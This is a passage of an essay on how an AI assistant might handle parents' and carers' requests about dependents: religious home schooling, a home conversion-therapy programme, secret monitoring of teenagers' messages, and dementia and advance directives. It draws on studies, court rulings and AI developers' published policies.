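If learning only from their parents damaged children, we might expect studies of home schooling to show it. The best-known results come from Lawrence Rudner, who in 1999 reported the test scores of more than 20,000 American home-schooled children. Their median scores were typically between the 70th and 80th percentiles. But their parents had all chosen the same testing service, run by Bob Jones University, a Christian institution, and were on average better educated than other parents. Rudner warned that the scores did not show that home schooling was better.

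Selective volunteering alone can produce much of an advantage like this. Suppose home-schooled children do exactly as well as other children, but parents whose children are in the top half are three times as likely to volunteer for a study. The median home-schooled child in the study would still score at about the 67th percentile.

In 2011, Sandra Martin-Chang and colleagues made a closer comparison of 37 home-schooled children and 37 public-school children in Canada. The 25 home-schooled children who followed a structured programme did better than the schoolchildren, and the 12 who learned without one did worse. These families had volunteered too, and 12 children are too few to conclude much from.

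Better samples are hard to get because about ten American states don't require parents to tell anyone that they are home-schooling, so nobody has a complete list of the children. This also makes the children harder to protect. In 2018, Connecticut's Office of the Child Advocate looked at 380 children whose parents had withdrawn them from six school districts to teach them at home. More than a third lived in families that had been the subject of at least one report of suspected abuse or neglect that officials had accepted for a response. A report doesn't prove abuse, and these families may not be typical of home-schoolers, many of whom never attend a school. But the figure is a good reason for someone outside the family to know which children are being taught at home.

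In *How to regulate faith schools* (2018), Clayton, Mason and colleagues propose that English parents who teach at home should have to register with the local authority and cover a national curriculum in civic, religious, ethical and moral education. They would still let these parents teach religion directively, which Clayton and Stevens define in *What is the Point of Religious Education?* as teaching that aims to get pupils to hold particular religious beliefs. This is a concession from Clayton, who thinks parents shouldn't enrol children in a religion at all. Under their proposal, a girl might hear about other religions only from a father who is trying to convince her that they are wrong. Mill's public examinations would at least check that she had understood those religions.

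The father of the twelve-year-old can't learn from any of this research whether leaving out evolution would harm her. Achievement tests concentrate on subjects like reading and mathematics, and a girl could do very well in both without ever having been taught about evolution.

### Explaining a faith, leaving something out, and teaching a falsehood

What an assistant would be putting in front of the child matters more than whether she learns at home. Compare three requests:

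- A Muslim mother wants a page explaining to her seven-year-old daughter why the family fasts during Ramadan.
- The father of the twelve-year-old wants a biology course that leaves out evolution.
- Another father wants a worksheet telling his nine-year-old son that scientists have never found a fossil of an animal between fish and four-legged animals.

The page about Ramadan will help the girl understand her own family better, and it does not deprive her of anything. A Christian or atheist child could learn from the same page.

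The biology course is harder to judge because every course leaves out most of what could be taught. No one thinks a father harms his daughter by not teaching her Portuguese. Leaving out evolution harms her only if she had some claim to learn it, or if she will need it and have no other chance to learn it. It also matters whether she knows that something is missing, because a girl who thinks she has studied all of biology has no reason to look up evolution when she is older.

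The worksheet is false. Scientists have found several such fossils, including *Tiktaalik*, which had scales and fins but also a neck and something like wrists. Teaching a child something false isn't always harmful. Parents tell children that Father Christmas comes down the chimney, and it is fine for an assistant to write them a letter from him. Most children work out the truth within a few years, often with their parents' help, and are not harmed by having believed the story. The father, however, wants his son to go on believing the worksheet, and to trust a false account of what scientists know whenever the subject comes up.

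Even so, the boy might never suffer for it. He could become a good dentist while believing that *Tiktaalik* doesn't exist. But wronging a child is different from harming one. Clayton, Mason and colleagues note in *The Political Morality of School Composition* that a school policy can violate someone's rights without making anyone worse off. Deceiving a boy who trusts what he reads may wrong him in this way. People with very different views of the good life, including most religious parents, condemn deception.

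The father could reply that he isn't deceiving anyone, because he believes the worksheet. That is a fair defence of him, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that knows about *Tiktaalik* and would be writing for a child who takes the worksheet to be true.

### When the reader doesn't know the framework

Claude's constitution says that Claude isn't being deceptive if it answers accurately within a framework whose presumption is clear from context. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The user knows what kind of answer this is, and can ask Claude directly what it thinks of tarot. The same rule seems well suited to religious questions.

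Claude's answer to the tarot user is honest because the user understands that it describes what the cards mean within tarot, and can ask Claude whether tarot works. The mother who asks about Ramadan is in the same position, but her seven-year-old daughter isn't. The daughter may read "God gave the Qur'an to Muhammad" as the same sort of sentence as "Paris is in France", and she can't ask Claude about it, because she may not know that Claude wrote the page.

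If an assistant could never write for a reader like that, it could write almost nothing religious for small children, which would be absurd. The constitution doesn't impose this limit, because its honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Its principles on avoiding harm govern whether Claude should help one person mislead another. The mother's page is therefore not a lie by Claude, but Claude must still decide whether a misleading text would harm a child, and people disagree about that.

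OpenAI's rule is broader. Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the model should not by default mislead users, developers or third parties, even by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. This would seem to protect the nine-year-old as a third party, but the rule has only user-level authority, so his father could override it with an explicit instruction.

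OpenAI's example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat has a similar gap. The model replies that scientists disagree with him and that it isn't there to persuade him. This is a sensible way to treat an adult, but if he then asks for a geography lesson for his children, they won't see that reply unless he shows it to them.

A better approach is to say in the text who holds the belief. "Muslims believe that God gave the Qur'an to Muhammad" is true whether or not God did, and a seven-year-old can understand it, particularly one whose neighbors don't fast. "In our family, we believe" works too. A bedtime story that a parent reads aloud hardly needs this, because the parent is there to answer questions.

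This doesn't justify the worksheet. An assistant could write "Our church teaches that God made each kind of animal separately", which accurately reports a doctrine. "Scientists have never found" is a claim about scientists, and it is false in any framework. The assistant can apply this distinction to every religion alike without saying whether God made the animals. The distinction isn't completely neutral, since a father who thinks scripture is better evidence than any fossil may feel that it already favours science. But the assistant can still state his doctrine fully and correctly, leaving out only the false claim about what scientists have found.

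### A programme to change a son's orientation

Suppose a father asks for a six-week programme to stop his fourteen-year-old son being attracted to boys. He wants daily readings on what their church teaches about sex, no mention of happy gay adults, and a promise that the attraction will fade if the boy works hard. This is a home version of conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The promise is false, and the programme puts the boy at much greater risk than a bad biology lesson would.

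As far as anyone knows, conversion therapy does not do what it promises. In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association found that little of the research was sound, but concluded that the therapy was unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction. In a survey of more than 35,000 LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24, which the American Medical Association (2019) cites, 13% said they had undergone it, most of them before they turned 18.

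In a 2018 study, Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 245 LGBT adults in California, aged 21 to 25, about their parents' efforts to change their orientation. Of those whose parents had tried to do so during their adolescence, 48% had attempted suicide at some point, compared with 22% of those who had experienced no such efforts. The figure was 63% for those whose parents had also involved a therapist or religious leader. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Wholly unethical’* (2019) likewise reports a link between being sent to conversion therapists by parents and having depression and suicidal thoughts as a young adult.

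These results are limited because the participants relied on memory, and a study of LGBT adults leaves out anyone who no longer identifies that way. Parents who try to change a child may also reject him in other ways, so some of the difference may come from that rejection. CMDA, a Christian doctors' association, says there is no evidence that modern talk therapy with licensed professionals causes harm, and asks where the documented complaints are. The absence of complaints is weak evidence, because a fourteen-year-old whose parents chose the therapist is unlikely to write to a licensing board. At the other extreme, Williams (2023) argues that practising conversion therapy on minors is child abuse. The studies don't establish how much harm a conversation with a counsellor does, but they suggest that a father's six-week campaign carries a significant risk of serious harm, and there is no good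 evidence that it has any benefit.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an easier case about conversion therapy. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that the practice is outdated and harmful, and the model should write it, citing medical bodies and adding that the criticism isn't aimed at any religion. The example doesn't address what the model should do for a father who wants to carry out the practice.

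American law has recently become less useful as a guide. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the counsellor Kaley Chiles challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. About two dozen states have bans on conversion therapy (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against Colo. ban on conversion therapy for LGBT kids*). Chiles only talks to her clients, and she did not dispute the state's power to ban physical methods, such as electric shocks.

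The Court ruled for her, eight to one. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that Colorado let her support a client who was exploring an identity or changing gender, but forbade her to help a client who wanted to change in the other direction. He concluded that the law therefore regulated her speech by viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that didn't favour one viewpoint would be a harder case. Justice Jackson dissented. Stohr, in *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, quotes her objection that Chiles "is providing therapy to minors as a licensed health-care professional".

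The Court's ruling restricts states, not companies, so an assistant can still decline. The Court also did not decide that conversion therapy is safe. Chiles's own argument does little to support the father, because she said she sets no goals in advance and helps clients, including young ones, reach their own. Here the father has chosen the goal, and his son may not share it.

An assistant can refuse the programme because it probably won't work and may put the boy in danger, without judging whether gay relationships are good. If someone invented a painless method that worked, the evidence of harm would no longer apply, and the assistant would need another reason to refuse. It could argue that the boy should decide such things for himself, as Clayton would, or that nothing about him needs correcting. Parents who believe that acting on the attraction is a grave sin would reject the second argument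 and perhaps the first.

No such method exists, so the assistant doesn't need to settle this to answer the father. It should decline to help with the programme, tell him what the research found, and encourage him to let his son know he is still loved. If he wants help explaining what their church teaches about sex, it can write that accurately, without promising that prayer will change who the boy is attracted to.

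### The biology course under the four views

If the parent can decide for the child, the assistant should tell the father what his daughter will miss and then write the biology course without evolution. It would still correct his factual errors, just as it would if he were studying biology himself.

An assistant using the harm threshold would also write it, because a twelve-year-old who doesn't study evolution this year is not at significant risk of serious harm. The answer could change if her father later asked for geology lessons that omit the age of the Earth and history lessons that omit everything before Abraham. She might then grow up unable to follow much of what other people know.

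Those who want to keep her future open would look mainly at her age. Not having studied evolution at twelve limits her very little, but if she still hasn't studied it by eighteen, she may struggle to study biology at university. A moderate defender of this view could write the course without evolution now and urge the father to cover it before she takes any exams that matter. Clayton would include evolution from the start, as science that citizens need.

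An assistant that judged for itself what is good for the girl would probably conclude that she should learn about evolution. This is partly because the subject is useful, but plenty of people live well without it, so the conclusion also depends on a judgment that understanding where living things came from is part of a good life. Her father may think that a secure faith is worth more. Even if the assistant disagrees with him, that doesn't clearly favour refusing to help. If he would otherwise buy a course full of false claims about fossils, a good course with one large gap is better for her.

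So every view except Clayton's gives some reason to write the course. The assistant should first offer a course that includes both evolution and the family's objections, as Mill's rule for disputed subjects suggests. If the father turns that down, the assistant should write the shorter course without hiding the gap. In the introduction, it could tell the girl that the course doesn't cover how living things came to be so different from one another, that biologists have studied this a great deal, and that she can ask her father about it. He can delete that sentence, but the assistant shouldn't call the course complete.

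Some chapters will be awkward without evolution. For example, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through natural selection, because the ones that survive treatment multiply. Many people who reject evolution accept change on this scale, so the father may not mind a paragraph about it. If he does, the assistant can leave resistance out as well, but it shouldn't make up another explanation for his daughter to learn.

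## Monitoring: older children who would object if asked

A fifteen-year-old who discovers that her mother has been secretly reading her messages will probably be furious, whereas a twelve-year-old who studies biology without evolution may never notice the gap. The fifteen-year-old can also give reasons for her objection, which a four-year-old facing a vaccine can't. Most people would give her objection more weight than the younger child's, but they disagree about how much more, and about whether it can outweigh her mother's fear for her safety.

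### The right to be heard and the right to privacy

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect the guidance parents give, as long as it fits the child's "evolving capacities", so parents should direct a child less as the child becomes more capable. Article 12 gives any child who can form views the right to express them on all matters affecting the child, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence.

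The daughter has a right to be heard about her phone, but her mother may still decide against her, and monitoring for a good reason may not count as "arbitrary." In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. Secret monitoring is especially hard to justify under Article 12, because a girl can't give her views on something she doesn't know about.

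English law has the best-known test of when children can decide for themselves. In 1980 the health department told doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, give contraception to girls under sixteen without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, went to court to challenge this advice. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her in 1985 by three to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up their own mind on the matter. Lord Fraser reasoned that parents have rights over a child for the child's benefit, not the parents'.

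A child can pass the Gillick test for one decision and fail it for another, since she might understand what a filling involves but not what chemotherapy does. In principle, she is also free to choose unwisely, because the test concerns only her understanding. But English judges have been more willing to let competent teenagers accept treatment than refuse it. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a sixteen-year-old girl's refusal of treatment for anorexia even if she was competent to refuse.

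In 2006 another mother, Sue Axon, argued that doctors should at least have to tell parents when a girl under sixteen asked about contraception or abortion. The High Court disagreed, partly because girls who expected their parents to find out might not seek advice. A mother can bypass that confidentiality by reading the messages her daughter sends to a clinic.

American law is more lenient toward such a mother. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman who had secretly taped her fourteen-year-old daughter's phone calls. Federal law allows taping if one person on the call consents, and the court held that a parent can consent for a child if the parent reasonably and sincerely believes that the taping is necessary for the child's welfare. In effect, the mother gave permission that her daughter would have refused. But the court sent the case back because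 the mother's real motive was in dispute.

### What parents learn by watching

A study of 703 fourteen-year-olds and their parents, published in 2000 by Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, psychologists in Sweden, found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives came mainly from what the children chose to tell them. Researchers had previously thought they had good evidence that close monitoring keeps teenagers out of trouble, but most of their questionnaires asked how much parents knew about a child's friends and whereabouts, not how they had found out. Stattin and Kerr measured the two separately.

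Later Swedish research had similar findings. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports that teenagers who tell their parents more have fewer mental health problems and take fewer risks. Parents' rules help prevent crime, but their questions don't, and can even make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who get on badly with their parents. Parents also tend to overestimate how much they know about their teenagers.

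This doesn't mean parents should stop asking. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* looked at changes within each family over time instead of comparing different families, and found that when parents asked more, teenagers told them more, and vice versa. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* offers a theory that could explain both results: teenagers open up to parents who are involved but not too controlling.

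*Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* argues that the field may have lost interest in monitoring too soon. Researchers had assumed that monitoring helps only by informing parents. But a boy who knows his father checks his location may stay away from a party even if his father never looks. This is a fair point in favour of open monitoring, but not of secret monitoring, which can't deter a girl who doesn't know about it.

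Teenagers may also discover that they are being secretly monitored. Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed 497 Dutch teenagers and their parents for three years. Teenagers who felt that their parents invaded their privacy became more secretive, and their mothers later knew less about them. The study measured what teenagers felt, so it can't show what happens when a parent is never caught. Such cases are hard to study because asking the teenager about the monitoring would reveal it.

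Evidence on monitoring apps is thinner. In 2018 Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had written of 37 online safety apps, and 76% gave the app one star. Many complained that the app invaded their privacy and had damaged their relationship with their parents. Children who are content with an app seldom review it, so the percentage is a poor guide to what children in general think. In a separate survey of 215 parents and teenagers, the same group found that parents who used these apps were more likely to have a teenager who had been victimised online. The apps may not have caused this, since parents often install them after something has gone wrong.

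Not all teenagers want less supervision. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* asked 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to compare their parents with a "good parent" in areas such as phone use, health and money. Depending on the area, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought they should monitor them less. In every area, at least half wanted no change. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks, so some of the teenagers who most need attention would welcome it.

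A teenager's secrecy is weak evidence of danger. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* points out that keeping secrets is typical at this age, particularly when a teenager expects to get in trouble for telling the truth.

Software that copies every message will also show a mother things she wasn't looking for, perhaps a message in which her daughter tells a friend that she is attracted to girls. Some parents would accept this, if awkwardly, but others might start the kind of campaign that the father in the previous section wanted for his son. Researchers at Chapin Hall, a policy centre at the University of Chicago, found that young LGBT people in the United States were more than twice as likely as others to have been homeless in the past year. Family rejection is one of several causes.

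A message could also be a request for help. Suppose a girl writes to her aunt that her stepfather hits her. If he reads the message first, he can punish her for it, take the phone, and prepare an explanation before the aunt calls.

### When the teenager is also a user

When the daughter uses an assistant herself, she is the user and her mother is the third party, the reverse of their roles when her mother uses it. OpenAI has had to decide how much power a parent should have over a child's own conversations.

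OpenAI explained that its October 2025 Model Spec allowed system-level rules to vary with a user's age. In December 2025 it added Under-18 Principles, which commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline support, being open about what to expect, and treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. The model should take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced an updated version in August. It says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

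According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and image generation, or turn off one safeguard on sensitive content. The teenager has to accept the link and can see the settings but not change them. Either can end the link, though the parent receives a notice if the teenager does. The link ends automatically when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as eighteen.

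Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) refers to teenagers' "own privacy rights". There are three exceptions, in which a parent learns that something is wrong but doesn't get a transcript:

- Trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm.
- They find behaviour that may be a sign of disordered eating, which OpenAI added in August 2026.
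- OpenAI closes the account over conversations about acts of violence, which it added in July 2026.

This uses something like a harm threshold to protect the teenager's privacy, because the parent learns something only when the danger seems serious. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the original announcement, accepts that some alarms will be false but holds that alerting a parent who can step in is better than staying silent. That is usually sensible, but it assumes that the parent will help.

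*ChatGPT for Teens*, a test by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, included an invented fourteen-year-old who was suicidal and lived with an abusive father. One message in the test was "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." A teenager can link their ChatGPT account to only one parent at a time. If that parent is the dangerous one, they receive the safety alerts and are also notified if the teenager breaks the link.

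The alerts may also fail to arrive. Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new linked accounts, for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Over weeks of testing, the group received four alerts in total. Two came within an hour of the first crisis message, one came after three hours, and one came after three days. The group concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations and not on how serious any one of them is, but four alerts are too few to establish that. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. But others had, so a mother can't take the absence of an alert as a sign that her daughter is safe.

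A parent may not have set up the controls. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, based on experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them.

### What parents want to see

Many parents would like more access than OpenAI gives them. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. The researchers showed the parents up to twelve invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and asked what worried them and what they would want to know. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, and thirteen wanted full transcripts. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. A few raised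 the child's privacy themselves, and some said safety should come first.

The sample is small, and looking at a dozen troubling examples may have made parents want more control than they would at home. Driscoll and colleagues also interviewed no children, so the study doesn't show what a teenager would accept. The researchers propose that privacy should be the default, and that parents who want more control should have to give a purpose and a time limit.

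They also mention lawsuits accusing chatbot developers of undermining parental authority. Their interviews contain a milder version of this complaint. In one exchange, a child asks whether they can climb on the roof to see the stars better, and the chatbot's reply seems helpful but weakens a parent's approach to safety. Ten of the parents wanted the chatbot to send children back to their parents or family for guidance in some situations.

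The complaint is reasonable when a parent has banned climbing on the roof and a chatbot explains how to do it carefully. But if parents have authority for the child's benefit, as Lord Fraser held, a chatbot doesn't undermine it by giving an abused girl the number of a helpline. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes that AI systems should not encourage teenagers to keep secrets from "trusted adults". That wording helps because a girl may have good reason not to trust her father, and an assistant can encourage her to talk to her aunt instead.

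### Three reasons for reading a daughter's messages

OpenAI won't show a mother her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, even if she contacts its support staff. It would be odd if ChatGPT then helped her secretly read what the girl writes to her friends, which is at least as private. But the mother's reason for asking matters. Suppose she gives one of three:

- Her daughter has become quiet and is always on her phone. Nothing else seems wrong.
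- A "seventeen-year-old boy" whom nobody has met has sent her daughter gift cards, asked her to switch to an app that deletes messages, and told her not to tell her mother.
- She wants to know whether her daughter is gay.

| View | General worry | Possible predator | Whether she is gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent speaks for the child | Suggest talking first, then help | Help at once | Help if the mother is sincerely trying to do what is good for her daughter |
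| Harm threshold | Help, since being read is unlikely to harm her seriously | Help at once | Decline if the family might reject her or try to change her |
| Open future | Decline, and suggest open rules that loosen as she gets older | Help, because abuse could damage her later life | Decline, because she can't take back what her mother learns |
| Best interests | Decline, and help them talk | Help, but only with this contact | Decline |

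The harm threshold seems to permit too much when a parent has only a general worry. It worked well for the father who wanted to withdraw his seven-year-old from speech therapy, but he was acting openly, and his son was too young to have much of a say. A fifteen-year-old is old enough to have a say, and monitoring her secretly takes it away for very little benefit. The messages also belong partly to her friends, over whom her mother has no authority. The software creates a further risk because the data it handles can leak. In 2024, a breach at mSpy, an app that many parents use to monitor children, exposed millions of customer-support records.

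The assistant should decline to help install the secret software and explain why. It can help the mother plan a conversation, perhaps in the car, where neither of them has to look at the other. If she still wants to check the phone, it can help her plan checks that her daughter knows about, such as looking through the phone together on Sundays for the next two months. With a nine-year-old, the assistant should help set up monitoring that the child knows about, even if the child complains.

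The case of the possible predator is different because the danger is specific and may be close. The assistant should help the mother read her daughter's messages with that account right away, without asking her daughter first, since the girl might warn him or delete them. It should tell her to save what she finds, contact the police, and not confront him or pretend to be her daughter. In the United States, she can also report him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. She doesn't need to read the girl's messages to her best friend. She should tell the girl soon what she did and why, before the girl finds out some other way.

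A mother who wants to know whether her daughter is gay may have noticed that the girl seems unhappy and want to tell her that being gay is fine. But she can do that without monitoring her, for instance by speaking warmly about a gay cousin at dinner. If the mother instead plans to stop her daughter from being gay, the girl could be in danger. The assistant should decline to help her find out in both cases, and it doesn't need to judge gay relationships to do so. It should give the same answer to an atheist father who wants to know whether his daughter has started praying.

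### Whether a daughter's likely wishes settle the matter

An assistant might try to avoid judging what is good for the daughter by considering what she would want. For a four-year-old this is mostly guesswork, but a fifteen-year-old has opinions, and her mother can usually ask her. Being able to ask is the best argument against monitoring her secretly when there is no emergency. An assistant that suggests asking her doesn't have to decide whether privacy is good for teenagers, because she may say she doesn't mind being monitored.

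But following her wishes would be wrong in the case of the predator. If asked tonight, she would probably say that her mother should leave her and the boy alone. The assistant could reply that she believes he is seventeen, and that she would want help if she knew he was forty and had lied to her from the start. Correcting a false belief like this is fairly neutral, because hardly anyone wants to be deceived that way, whatever their view of a good life.

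Now suppose he is twenty-four, she knows it, and she says they are in love. She has no false belief about his age to correct. The assistant could cite the law in any American state, where the age of consent is at least sixteen, but not in Sweden, where it is fifteen and a mother has much the same reason to worry. The assistant could also say that the girl isn't mature enough to decide, as a court using the Gillick test might, but she may understand perfectly well what sex can lead to and what her mother thinks. If the assistant calls her immature mainly because she wants to be with him, it is judging her choice rather than her understanding.

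An assistant also needs a reason to give weight to a fifteen-year-old girl's wish for privacy. Some parents think a girl should have no secrets from her family until she marries, and they would not think that wish counts for much. An assistant that takes it seriously assumes that she should have some say over her own life. Most parents would agree, including many who check phones, but this is still a view about how children should grow up.

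The assistant should help the mother of the fifteen-year-old girl with the twenty-four-year-old boyfriend find out enough to protect her daughter, starting with what the girl will say openly. It should help because the relationship is likely to be bad for the girl, even though she would call it the best thing in her life.

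## Dependent adults and the people who decide for them

A fifteen-year-old's values are still changing, so her mother can't settle an argument about her phone by working out what the girl will want in ten years. A woman of eighty-one has usually had much the same values for decades, and her son knows many of them. If an assistant can ever rely on a dependent's own values instead of a view of what is good for her, it should be able to in the older woman's case. It would find out what she cares about and help her son act on it, even if he or the assistant disagreed with her choices.

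### Who may decide, and by what standard

Unlike a parent with a young child, a son has little authority over his mother until she or a court gives it to him. While she still understands what it means, she can sign a *power of attorney*, a document that names someone to act for her. If she never signed one, a court can appoint a *guardian*. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explains that state laws provide for these appointments and that courts oversee the guardians, who may be relatives or professionals. Either kind of authority may be limited. In England, for example, a power of attorney that covers only money does not let a son decide where his mother lives.

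A son with the right power still needs a standard for using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of priority in law and medical ethics. The son should first follow any *advance directive*, an instruction his mother left for this situation. If there isn't one, he should use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have, based on her past choices and values. He should rely on her best interests, in the general sense of comfort and freedom from pain, only if he knows too little about her to do that.

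England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses the term "best interests" but gives the person's own views a much larger part. Whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had it now. They must also encourage her to take part and, where practicable, consult the people who care for her. A son with a power of attorney has the same duties. The Act gives neither past nor present wishes priority. It leaves "best interests" undefined because, according to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions.

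These duties begin only when she can't make the decision herself. Under the principles in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s1*, other people must assume she can make it, give her all practicable help to do so, and not conclude that she can't just because her choice is unwise.

*Supported decision-making* would leave the decision with her even then. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as others, meaning the power to hold rights and make legally valid decisions. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this as requiring states to abolish guardianship and every other system in which one person decides for another. Helpers may explain the options or interpret unusual ways of communicating. If they still can't tell what an adult wants,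 they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not on her best interests. Committee member Theresia Degener rejected deciding for disabled people "even when it is thought to be in their 'best interests'" (UN News, 2014).

The United Nations (2018) later changed an "and" to an "or" in the committee's definition of substitute decision-making, so a system now meets the definition if it has any one of three features, such as basing decisions on a person's objective best interests. Governments have been slow to follow the committee. The International Disability Alliance (2025) has collected the committee's recent findings, which include concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland.

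Supported decision-making suits a man with a learning disability who can choose between two flats once he has visited both. It is harder to apply to a woman with dementia who wants to go out on a January night to find her parents, who died forty years ago. The committee defends the right to take risks and make mistakes, but she doesn't know that she is taking a risk. Her helper has to judge whether she really wants to leave the house or to be with people who love her, and "will and preferences" could refer to either.

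### Margo's earlier wishes and her present life

Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no obvious order, and didn't seem able to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

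Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive. His argument goes back to *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which asks why anyone should respect other people's bad decisions. He rejects the answer that people generally know best what is good for them, because we let people smoke even when they think they should stop. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape a life around their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do that, so her present demands lack the authority of her earlier decision, which she made as part of deciding what her whole life should be like.

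Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy* and accepts that it has harsh consequences. If a patient with serious dementia begged for treatment that she had earlier refused, respect for her autonomy would require her doctors to withhold it. He allows that they might have other good reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but holds that doing so would violate her autonomy.

Dworkin also denied that treatment would be in Margo's best interests. Carter explains that Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, in things people enjoy doing, from *critical interests*, in what makes their lives genuinely better. Margo enjoys painting, but Dworkin thought she could no longer form an opinion about how her life as a whole should go. He therefore thought her earlier opinion, that she shouldn't go on living like this, still counted.

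The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Her later essay, *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), cites psychological research showing that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their wellbeing. Patients often adapt to lives they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values that led them to write a directive. Dresser wants doctors and families to ask how each option would affect the patient now.

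Her point about forecasting is strong when someone signed a directive because she expected to be miserable. It doesn't help with a retired judge who nursed her own cheerful, confused mother for six years and then wrote, "I know I may be happy like that, and I don't want it." She made no mistake about the facts, so if her doctors treat her anyway, they do so because they think her present happiness matters more than her earlier judgment of it.

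Others have looked for a middle position. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska argues that many people with dementia still have critical interests because they can value things, not just want them. For example, a man may think it right to help the other residents and feel ashamed when he doesn't. That value is still his even if someone else has to work out how to act on it. Carter goes further and would have decision-makers give weight to a patient's current settled dispositions, which in simple cases means overruling a directive like Margo's.

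Families face milder versions of this conflict every day. Suppose a daughter asks an assistant for a week of menus for her father, who has dementia. He was a vegetarian for forty years because he thought killing animals was wrong, but he now takes ham off other people's plates at his day centre. Substituted judgment would keep meat off the menu, while a standard based on what he enjoys now would put it on. The assistant can mostly avoid choosing here by planning salty, smoky meals without meat and suggesting that nobody take the ham away from him, but it can't avoid choosing when the question is whether to give antibiotics.

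Better records would not remove the problem. David Shalowitz and colleagues found in a 2006 review that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writing might do better. An assistant with twenty years of Margo's emails might predict very accurately what she would have said at sixty. But Dworkin himself held that such predictions are only evidence about her best interests, because precedent autonomy requires a decision she actually made. Even an accurate prediction would not show that her wishes at sixty should override what she wants at eighty.

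An assistant can therefore usually rely on a dependent's own values, because past and present values usually agree well enough. For example, it can help a devout woman's family find her a home with a chapel without taking a view on prayer. When a dependent's past and present values conflict, the assistant has to decide whether to judge a life as a whole or by how it feels to the person living it, which requires a view about what makes a life good. In Margo's case Dresser's answer seems better, because Margo would lose a life she enjoys for a conviction she no longer holds. But a valid refusal may bind her doctors, so an assistant helping Margo's daughter should explain the law and help her describe how Margo is now, and it should never help her hide the directive.

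### Adults who never had a settled view

Some adults have never been able to make the kind of decision that substituted judgment is meant to reconstruct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that they may still have strong, individual attachments. For example, a man with a severe intellectual disability may never have understood a tenancy agreement but love swimming and one particular support worker. If his sister asks an assistant to compare two homes for him, the pool and the support worker should count for a lot. His attachments shouldn't decide everything, though, because he may also love something that would seriously harm him, such as unlimited cola when he has diabetes.

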